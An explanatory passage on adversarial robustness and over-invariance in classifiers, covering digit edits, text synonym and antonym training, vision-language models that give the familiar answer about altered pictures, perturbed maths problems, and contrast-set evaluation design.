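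Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier with certified robustness. Its makers had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it keeps the original label under every perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of up to 0.4. It gave the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic edits at this limit, which included edits that had not changed people's minds. But it agreed with the human judges on only 63% of them (60% in the paper's introduction), and on 12% of the handmade edits.

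The low score follows almost directly from the edits. People gave 88% of the handmade digits a new label, so a classifier that never changed its answer could agree with them on at most the other 12%. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees only that the classifier's answer won't change.

### How much depends on the comparison

The size of the effect depends heavily on which ordinary network is the baseline. In the version by Jacobsen and colleagues, the undefended network agreed with people on only 54% of the successful ℓ0 edits, compared with 80% for the later baseline. ABS (58%) and the network with ℓ∞ training (56%) did slightly better than that 54%. On the ℓ∞ edits, the undefended network scored 0%, which left no gap, whereas the later baseline scored 33%, or only seven of the 21 successful edits.

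A follow-up by Rauter and colleagues avoids this difficulty by using one network design for both ordinary and adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised accuracy on perturbed digits from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered agreement with people on hand-edited digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. The 22-point drop over 100 digits is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study tested a single design on the same sort of simple image.

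Tramèr and colleagues also tried data augmentation as a remedy, adding altered copies of the training images with their original labels. In the artificial problem, an engineer who knows that x₂ is irrelevant can randomise it during training, so that only x₁ predicts the label. For the digits, the researchers rotated and shifted each image slightly before adding the worst perturbation. The resulting networks agreed with people more often about the ℓ∞ edits, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network. Augmentation might help less elsewhere, because the program that made these edits also used rotations and shifts.

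### Whether the limits for photographs are small enough

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers could withstand large perturbations. A critic can reply that the problem arises only when the perturbation limit is that large. The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is only 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers and 32/255 was enough to gradually turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. They suspect that defences aimed at 32/255 are already over-invariant, but the usual limit still looks safe.

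Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even changes limited to 8/255 sometimes make an image's original label wrong. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 74% of images under attack, three points above the previous record. They estimated that, with larger networks and more training images, this score would level off near 90%. After showing people some of the attack images that had misled their best network, they estimated that the original label no longer suited about 10% of all attacked images, so people would also score about 90%.

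If those images are all among the 26% that the network got wrong, more than a third of its apparent errors were not clearly errors. The human study was small, so the 10% figure is rough, and it probably also depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that perturbations made to mislead a robust network also mislead people more easily, so a perturbation limit that is safe for testing a less robust network may be too large for a more robust one.

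The network changed its answer on these images, so they do not show that it was over-invariant. A classifier would have to be over-invariant to score 100%, because it would have to keep the label "horse" on pictures that people no longer see as horses. Some of the pictures may have become unclear without clearly showing another class, in which case no new label is correct. The logical argument therefore implies a limit on useful robust accuracy for CIFAR-10, but even the best classifier in Bunzel's comparison is still well below it.

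### Borrowing strength from the background

Adversarial training can also do harm even when the limit includes no essential changes. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that it encourages a classifier to use features that merely accompany the right answer, such as a photograph's background. They prove this for linear regression, in which a weighted sum of features predicts a number.

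Using the background can make a classifier's score harder to change, even though the background does not determine what the object is. Suppose the object and the background each contribute a feature with a value of 1 in a typical photograph. One classifier uses only the object feature and another averages the two, so both give the photograph a score of 1. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can lower the first score by up to ε, but it can lower the second by only ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71ε, because it must be split between two features.

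An ℓ∞ limit removes this advantage, because a perturbation can move both features by ε at once and lower the second score by 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε. Moayeri and colleagues find that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on the background only if the background feature varies on a larger scale than the object feature. In Tramèr and colleagues' artificial problem, x₂ has twice the scale of x₁, so the two effects may be related.

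To test the prediction, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary ones. They used pictures of objects against new backgrounds, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a picture of any class. Nine of the ten networks with ℓ2 training lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background came from any class instead of the same class, but only five of the ten with ℓ∞ training did. Among networks of one design, the one with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%. In a second test, on land and water birds, the counts were ten out of ten for ℓ2 training and six out of ten for ℓ∞.

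A new background is a surface change if the question is about the object, so these errors show over-sensitivity to changes outside the limit. The evidence for over-invariance is less direct. Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to parts of each picture, and found that ℓ2 training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. Such a network should respond less when the object changes and the background stays the same, but the test does not measure this because noise does not turn one object into another.

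### Evidence in the opposite direction

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that adversarial training can make a network less likely to treat different images as the same. They adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its representation, the list of values in the network's last layer before the answer, nearly matched that of a second photograph.

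With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first photograph, even though the network represented it almost exactly as it did the second. With an adversarially trained network, the result looked like the second photograph. Images that look quite different therefore rarely share a representation in the adversarially trained network, though such pairs are easy to make for the ordinary one. The digit experiment would suggest the opposite.

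Part of the improvement is resistance to small perturbations, described differently. In the ordinary network, the adjusted image's pixels are close to those of the first photograph. If the network misclassifies that image, a tester who starts from the first photograph sees a small change that wrongly altered the judgement, while one who starts from the second sees a large change that wrongly left it the same. Training that prevents one failure therefore prevents the other. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Engstrom and colleagues could not closely match the second photograph's representation in the robust network until they allowed changes much larger than those used in its training.

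Tramèr and colleagues reply that the two findings concern different things. A classifier may represent a 3 and the 5 made from it differently and still answer "3" to both, because many representations lead to the same answer. Their edits were also small, whereas Engstrom and colleagues let images change completely. So adversarial training may make a network better at telling unrelated pictures apart but worse at noticing a small edit that changes the answer.

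### Synonyms and antonyms

A similar conflict appears in text, where a list of permitted word swaps replaces the distance limit ε. Chen and colleagues used SAFER, a training method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms while keeping the label. It treats words as synonyms if the vectors representing their meanings are close enough. If the list includes a word with a different meaning, training rewards the model for ignoring the difference, as training with too large an ε does for images.

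A synonym attack succeeds if replacing words with synonyms changes the model's answer. An antonym attack succeeds if replacing one word with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the second follows from the first, SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36% to 11%, while the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate fell from 31% to 10% for synonym attacks and rose from 56% to 67% for antonym attacks.

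The effect depends on the training method and on the edit. A2T, a version of ordinary adversarial training for text, lowered BERT's synonym failures on MNLI from 36.6% to 21.7% and left its antonym failures almost unchanged. On QQP, a dataset of paired questions, it reduced both. When Chen and colleagues inserted or removed a negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off with SAFER on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. SAFER produced the largest gains against synonyms, so the harm may appear only when training strongly favours stability.

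Antonym swaps also do not always change the correct label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that we should have some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the advice odd, but the conclusion still follows because it depends on the second half of the sentence. A model that keeps its answer is right, but the measure counts this as a successful attack. To reduce the problem, they left out sentence pairs whose label an antonym was unlikely to change, and they judged that most of the remaining swaps did change the meaning. Some of the rise from 56% to 63% may still reflect greater stability on swaps that did not change the correct label.

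### Training on both kinds of change

If training on surface changes alone causes the trouble, adding essential changes might prevent it. Chen and colleagues call their method balanced adversarial training. For each sentence pair x, it creates one version with synonyms, x_s, and one with an antonym, x_a. It then adds a penalty that depends on the distances, d, between the model's representations of the three:

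max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

The distances range from 0 to 1, and the margin m worked best near 1. With a margin of 1, if the synonym version is at a distance of 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3, the penalty is 0.8. Moving the antonym version out to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.2. The penalty therefore changes how the model measures distance, so that small changes in meaning count as large ones.

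The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT. Except for A2T, the MNLI figures are averages over repeated training runs. The MNLI figures differ slightly from the rounded figures above.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
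| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Balanced training reduced both failures compared with ordinary training, but it left the model much less resistant to synonyms than SAFER did. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than one percentage point. The antonyms in training and testing came from the same dictionary, so the model may have learned to react to those words more than to changes in meaning. If so, it would also react to harmless swaps such as the one about the weather. The experiments did not test such swaps separately.

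For digits, the timing of the two kinds of training mattered. Rauter and colleagues took the 500 relabelled digits that had not helped an ordinary classifier and added them either after adversarial training or throughout it.

| Training | Accuracy on perturbed digits | Accuracy on hand-edited digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then edited digits | 52.1% | 67.0% |
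| Both at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the edited digits afterwards undid much of the resistance to perturbations. Training on perturbed and edited digits together kept most of it, but no method was best in both columns. Which network makes the fewest errors overall depends on the share of altered inputs that contain essential changes. The network trained on both kinds of digits together makes the fewest if that share is between 43% and 90%. Below that range adversarial training alone does better, and above it ordinary training does.

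The scores also fluctuated during training. At one point the network reached 87% on perturbed digits and 76% on edited ones, so stopping training at a better moment might reduce the conflict. Even then, it agreed with people on fewer edited digits than the network with no robust training.

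## Current models that answer from the familiar case

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and write an answer. They are trained on a large share of the text and pictures on the internet, which show what most familiar things are like. If the question is "How many legs does this dog have?", a model only has to recognise a dog to give the canonical answer, the one that is right for an ordinary dog. Counting the legs changes the answer only if the dog in the picture has an unusual number, such as five.

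### An extra leg or an extra stripe

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built VLMBias, a test set of altered pictures of familiar things. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to alter the logos on cars and shoes, and wrote programs to draw flags, game boards and other abstract pictures with one element changed. They then asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", of five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

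All five models correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version.

| Subject | Change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Logos | A different number of stripes, circles or points | 6.13% |
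| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or shapes redrawn so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.87% |

The illusions raise the overall average, which is 11.4% without them. They came with yes-or-no questions, and half of the pictures were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%. The patterned grids are also unusual because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have learned the expected number in training. The wrong answers often matched the neighbouring cells instead.

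The models may have made some of the errors because they could not see a small detail. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos and 17.57% on shoe logos, and Vo and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller size of a badge in a photograph of a car. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the pictures were not all easy. But failure to see details does not alone explain the models' answers to a more direct question, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and its equivalents for the other subjects. A model that could not see the change and guessed should be right about half the time. The five models were right on only 25.11% of the altered pictures, because they usually said yes.

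### Pairs that differ in one part

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made a larger and cleaner comparison. The researchers used an image generator to draw an ordinary picture, such as a cat with one tail, and then change the number of one part while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. After checking the results by hand, they had 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, including giraffes, cottages and the Starbucks logo. They kept most of the numbers small because models also miscount large groups of objects that have no canonical number.

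Each question offered four numbers: the true one, the canonical one and two others. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of the models on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether a model counts what is in the picture.

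The models gave the canonical answer to 39.1% of the questions about altered pictures and another wrong answer to 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were canonical. If they had miscounted and then picked one of the three wrong numbers at random, the share would have been about a third. When they had to supply the number themselves instead of choosing from a list, they gave the canonical answer about as often (39.3% of the time), and their accuracy was 46.8%.

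The human scores somewhat overstate how well individuals do, because each is based on the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The participants had also passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that odd pictures might come up. The models had no such preparation. These advantages probably explain little of the 48-point gap, but an unprepared individual might well score below 97.5%.

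Models missed removed parts far more often than added ones. They gave the canonical answer to 64–67% of questions about pictures with something removed, such as an animal with three legs, and to 22–36% of questions about pictures with something added. Averaged over both question formats, accuracy on altered pictures was 20% for insects and similar creatures but 82% for houses, where only 9% of responses were the canonical answer. Houses vary in how many chimneys they have, so the expectation is weaker there, though chimneys are also easier to count than a spider's legs. Accuracy fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, partly because larger numbers are harder to count.

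The two studies differ on whether size helps. Vo and colleagues found that in two open model families, larger models gave canonical answers more often than smaller ones. In CounterCount, larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family, except for Gemma-3.

The newest commercial models in CounterCount, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, date from the summer of 2026. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off and limited answer length in their main runs, so the 49.5% applies to models that answer at once. It may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026 when they can reason at length or enlarge parts of a picture.

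### What recognising the subject does to the count

If recognising the subject triggers the canonical answer, a model should count better when the subject is harder to recognise. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. They also tried warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw, using a reasoning mode, and directly adjusting the models' attention, which is the weight a model gives to each piece of its input as it produces an answer.

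| Intervention | Models tested | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in canonical answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the rest of the picture | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning about altered images | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4, all open | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14, all open | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Blurring helped only a little, perhaps because a leg or a feather is often enough to identify the animal. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation seems to come from the picture rather than the name.

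Vo and colleagues got a larger effect by removing or changing the background. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and canonical answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so different mistakes replaced roughly half of the lost canonical answers. Many of these models apparently could not count the parts reliably even when the expectation was weaker.

A vision-language model divides a picture into small pieces and represents each as a list of numbers. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified the pieces that two models represented as the familiar animal (such as "peacock") and blocked them while the models produced their answers. On a mixture of ordinary and altered animals, this raised the accuracy of leg counts by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and by 17.9 points,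 from 40.9% to 58.8%, for Gemma-4 31B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen pieces helped less. Since the picture and the question stayed the same, this is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors.

The evidence needed for the right answer is often present inside the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. The classifier got 95.26% of leg counts right. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the edited parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it did not, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 19.6% more.

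It is less clear how many errors come from neglecting that evidence. Increasing attention to the edited parts gained only 3.3 points, even though the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best. They also had to specify which parts the model should attend to. The gain shows that some models had evidence they were not using, but most of the errors remained.

Reasoning produced a similarly small gain in CounterCount, and the three reasoning models in VLMBias did little better than the other two. On a subset of the VLMBias questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models produced more reasoning, and then declined. The decline may occur because models reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so it does not prove that long reasoning does harm. It is more telling that o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions. O4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures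 with software tools, but did so for only 29.66% of them. Being able to inspect a picture helps little if a model skips the inspection because the familiar subject makes the question look easy.

### Prompts that name the usual answer

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) strengthened the expectation by using prompts that draw attention to what is usually true before asking about the picture. They tested eight models, with reasoning switched off, on 1,469 altered pictures from five areas in their test set, PriVE-Bench. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the unaltered pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%.

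| Area | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures | Canonical answers to altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts of objects | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
| Logos and patterns on clothing | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
| Common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

For the brain scans, Sun and colleagues replaced the tumour region of one type of MRI image with the same region from another type, and asked models whether the region matched its surroundings. The low score on unaltered scans suggests that many models could not do this task even before the change, so the drop is weaker evidence about expectations than the other drops are.

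The prompts also make it unclear whether a model answers "two wings" because it associates birds with two wings or because it defers to the user, who has just mentioned that fact. Sun and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and its figures should not be read as error rates for ordinary questions.

They then tested whether a better view would help by giving the models enlarged or cropped versions of the relevant part. The most helpful of these views raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. Of the six open models, one gained 0.5 points and five did worse. Neither kind of view improved counting on average. Showing the original and altered pictures side by side worked better and raised the accuracy of seven of the eight models, but a user with only one picture can't make that comparison.

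### Training and examples as remedies

Training on unusual pictures is a partial remedy. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on the altered animals in VLMBias rose from 0% to between 21.8% and 34.6%, depending on the model and the training method. The gains on other VLMBias subjects were smaller and inconsistent, so the training did not teach the models to check the picture whenever a subject is familiar.

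Alam also tried making the pictures and questions less familiar, without further training the models. He turned the pictures upside down and asked for the number of "ITEMs", defined as visible legs, stripes or whatever the model had to count. Across 14 models and four of the VLMBias subjects, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.7%, and for animals from 3.6% to 22.2%. In the animal questions, the new wording may have helped both by removing the word "animal" and by specifying visible legs.

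Examples in the prompt had a larger effect. Vo and colleagues had reported that showing a model altered animals with the right answers did not help. Wang and colleagues gave models up to 32 worked examples, balanced as far as possible between ordinary and altered pictures and between the possible answers. With 16 examples, the largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures across five tasks, but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones, and small models gained less.

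The two studies used different models and prompts, so why they disagree is uncertain. The balance of the examples may matter. If a prompt contains only animals with an extra leg, a model can add one to the usual number, but that rule fails when the prompt mixes ordinary and altered animals.

In the counting task, examples raised the two largest models' scores on altered animals by about 30 points but lowered their scores on ordinary ones by 6 to 7 points. The gains were also smaller for animals with four or five legs than for animals with fewer. When Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes in a picture, examples did not reliably help, and they made the answers worse for some numbers. Examples seem to help a model use an ability it has, but do little when that ability is weak.

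### The same board under the opposite rule

In all these tests the essential change is in the picture, so a model might fail because it cannot see the change well enough. Alam avoided this problem by keeping the picture the same and changing the rule. He gave models finished boards from four simple games, including noughts and crosses and Connect Four, and asked them to name the winner or the loser. A player with three noughts in a row wins under the standard rule but loses under the reversed rule, which the prompt states in full. Reversing the rule is an essential change because it always swaps the correct answer.

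| Wording of the outcome | Standard rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Wins" and "loses" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Made-up words, KAP and POM | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| KAP and POM, defined as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2% | 53.5% |

With only two players, guessing scores 50%, so the 14 models were barely above chance when "wins" and "loses" were swapped. A model that ignored the stated rule would give the same answer in both conditions, so its two scores would add up to 100%. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, scored 63.3% and 34.1%, a total of 97.4%, as expected if it hardly used the rule. The average total across models was about 120%, so most models used the rule some of the time.

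The gap nearly vanished when the prompt used made-up words, although the boards and the logic of the task were the same. The models could therefore apply the reversed rule about as well as the standard one, and their trouble came from the usual meaning of winning. The gap also appeared when Alam replaced the picture with a board typed out in characters, which confirms that vision was not the cause. Reasoning step by step raised both scores, to 85.0% and 74.1%, but an 11-point gap remained unless the prompt used the made-up words.

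Alam calls this failure semantic fixation. Training could make it worse. Models trained only on the standard rule improved on that rule but fell below their starting point on the reversed one, and models trained only on the reversed rule did the opposite. Training on both rules in two of the games improved performance under both rules in the other two. Similarly, in the results with synonyms and antonyms, training on both kinds of change reduced both failures.

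### Mathematics problems whose usual method fails

A familiar mathematics problem has a familiar method as well as a familiar answer. In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 mathematically trained PhD students edited 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One edit, usually a changed number, left the method of solution intact. The other was also small but made the original method fail. Both edits changed the final answer, so both were essential changes.

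In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the version that the original method can't solve, the three people speak in a specific order, and the first and third speakers must both have been sitting next to the second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. Any of the ten people can speak second, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 of these orders meet the condition and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

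The table shows results for five of the 18 models, all from early 2025 or before.

| Model | Original problems | Method still works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The strongest models were not just repeating memorised answers, since the edits that kept the method made every such answer wrong. MetaMath-13B, an older model, may well have been doing so. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the part of the collection meant for training, but rose slightly on problems from the test part.

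The fall in the last column is harder to interpret because it mixes over-invariance with ordinary difficulty. Huang and colleagues told the editors that the new problem should need deeper understanding and harder skills, so a model could read it correctly, abandon the old method and still fail. Comparing the edited problems with unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty would separate the two effects, because only the edited problems have a familiar version that could mislead the model.

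For more direct evidence, Huang and colleagues inspected the written solutions behind 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model assumed the original conditions or applied the original technique without checking that it still worked. o1-mini got 60 of the 279 method-breaking versions wrong. If memorisation caused 40% of those errors, it would account for about 24 problems, or 9% of the set. With only 20 errors inspected, the true share of o1-mini's errors due to memorisation could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

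The seating problem also shows that a single wrong answer can mislead a tester. Huang and colleagues gave it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times, and the model was right half the time. Only 30% of the wrong answers came from relying on the original problem.

Giving a model the original mathematics problem with its solution sometimes made it worse at solving a version changed so that the original method no longer worked. This single worked example made the old method more prominent, whereas Wang and colleagues' examples included altered pictures, which showed the model that the familiar answer could be wrong.

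### Programs written from altered instructions

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reports a similar pattern in programming. It tested six models on 50 coding problems and checked each program against the original problem's tests. The models' programs still passed in 85% of cases after 90% of the words in the prompt were removed. When a single quantifier was reversed, such as "largest" to "smallest", only 54% of the programs reflected the change.

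The 85% figure isn't a rate of over-invariance, because a prompt that has lost nine-tenths of its words may no longer specify any problem, and then no new answer has become correct. If the remaining words are enough to identify a well-known problem, solving that problem is also a sensible guess. A fairer complaint is that the model should say it is guessing, as it should with the one-word questions that Feng and colleagues produced by deleting words.

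The reversed quantifier does change what the program should do, but the scoring makes the 54% unreliable. Any failure on the original tests counts as adaptation to the new instruction. Suppose a prompt that asked for the largest number in a list now asks for the smallest, and an original test uses the list 4, 9, 2, with 9 as the correct answer. A program that returns 2 fails this test because it has followed the new instruction. A program that returns 4 or crashes also fails, so it is counted as having adapted. Some models may have failed the original problem before the edit.

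The other 46% are more informative. A program that still passes the original tests has solved the old problem, so it is wrong for the new one as long as the tests include a case where the two answers differ. The study gives a reasonable estimate of how often the models ignored the reversal, but measuring how often they handled it correctly would require tests written for the altered problem.

### Whether it is reasonable to trust the familiar answer

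A defender of these models can reply that expectations are evidence. Pictures are often blurred or show only part of an object, and prompts contain mistakes. If five-legged dogs are very rare, a system that seems to detect a fifth leg is more likely to have misread the picture than to have found such a dog.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a system reads "five legs" from 95% of pictures of five-legged dogs and, by mistake, from 2% of pictures of ordinary dogs. If p is the share of five-legged dogs among the dogs it will be shown, a reading of "five" is correct with probability 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p)).

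| Share of dogs with five legs | Probability that a reading of "five" is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

If the system's vision is fairly good and exceptions are very rare, it should answer "four" even when it reads "five". It will be wrong about nearly every altered picture in a test set, but it will make fewer mistakes in ordinary use than a system that always reports what it reads.

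Two of the findings fit this account. Ordinary photographs often hide a leg behind another leg or a piece of furniture, so a missing part is weaker evidence of an unusual animal than an extra part, and models do miss removed parts more often. The account also predicts that weakening the expectation will cause some mistakes about ordinary pictures. With Wang and colleagues' examples, the largest models got much better at the counting task for altered animals but slightly worse for ordinary ones.

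The effect of a warning fits less well. Anyone told that some of the images are altered should treat exceptions as much more common than 1 in 10,000. If they take "some" to mean one in ten, then according to the table they should now trust a reading of "five". With a warning, the models in CounterCount improved by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Noisier vision would justify a smaller change, and the errors that remained after Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds suggest that many models have trouble counting. But people have the same expectations about dogs, and they counted correctly without the warning.

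Noise cannot explain the game results, because the prompt stated the reversed rule clearly and the models applied it when it came with made-up words. A user who writes "three in a row loses" probably has not made a slip when the whole rule is consistent, as it was in Alam's prompts. Guessing that a single word is a slip is sometimes reasonable, and correcting such slips helps a model cope with typing errors.

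Giving the familiar answer when the picture shows something else is over-invariance, even if that answer was a reasonable bet. The general rarity of exceptions can also be the wrong figure for judging that bet. People seldom ask how many wheels a parked car has unless something about it looks odd, so unusual cases will be more common in the questions a model receives than in the world.

A careful observer who was unsure could answer that the dog seems to have five legs but the picture may be misleading. The tests mostly don't allow this answer. CounterCount's multiple-choice questions allowed one word from a list, and VLMBias asked for a number in brackets. A model that was uncertain between four and five but answered four therefore gets the same score as one that did not detect the fifth leg.

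## How to specify a test set that checks both

A test set needs both surface changes and essential changes, because a faulty model can do well on either kind alone. A model that gives the same answer to every input passes any test made up only of surface changes. If a task has two possible answers, a model that switches its answer whenever the input changes will be right about every essential change to an item it first answered correctly.

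Suppose a tester has 100 items that models A, B and C all answer correctly. The tester makes two altered versions of each item, one with a surface edit and one with an essential edit. Model C gives both versions the same answer it gave the original.

| Model | Right after the surface edit | Right after the essential edit | Average | Right after both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 20 | 59 | 18 to 20 |
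| B | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 65 to 80 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A is right about both edits on at most 20 items, because it is right about only 20 essential edits. B gets 20 surface edits and 15 essential edits wrong, so it is right about both on at least 65 items, even if all 35 errors fall on different items. A test with only surface edits would put A 18 points ahead of B, and C ahead of both.

The last column is the paired score, the share of items on which a model is right about the original and both edited versions. C ignores every essential change, so its paired score is zero, although its average is 50%. The two separate totals only narrow the paired score to a range, so the tester has to record the results for each item.

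### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) develops a test of this sort for essential changes. It addresses a weakness of ordinary test sets, which share the gaps that people leave in the training data because both sets come from one collection. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" almost never appears in a pair whose second sentence follows from the first. A model can therefore treat the word as evidence that the second sentence does not follow, with almost no loss of accuracy on the test.

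Gardner and colleagues call the original test item, x, the pivot. The region around it contains similar inputs, x′, whose distance d(x, x′) from the pivot is less than ε, each with its own correct label. A contrast set is any sample from this region, usually chosen so that the labels differ from the pivot's. Text has no agreed distance measure, so in practice experts on the task decide which inputs count as similar. In one example, the model sees two pictures and has to judge whether a sentence about them is true. The pivot sentence says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose face each other in one of the pictures. Three edits changed "two" to "three", the dogs to cats, and "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored", and each made the sentence false.

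A model's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right, including the pivot. The researchers edited items from ten datasets and, for each dataset, tested a model that was at or near the best of its time. The scores are all percentages, but some measure accuracy and others measure F1 or exact matches, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Dataset | Task | Edits per item | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
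|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two pictures | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is favourable | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Find the word a phrase belongs to | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Judge whether an argument supports a claim | 1.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
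| DROP | Reason about numbers in a paragraph | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a text refers to | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a paragraph to a new situation | 1.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge answers about time | 1.0 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

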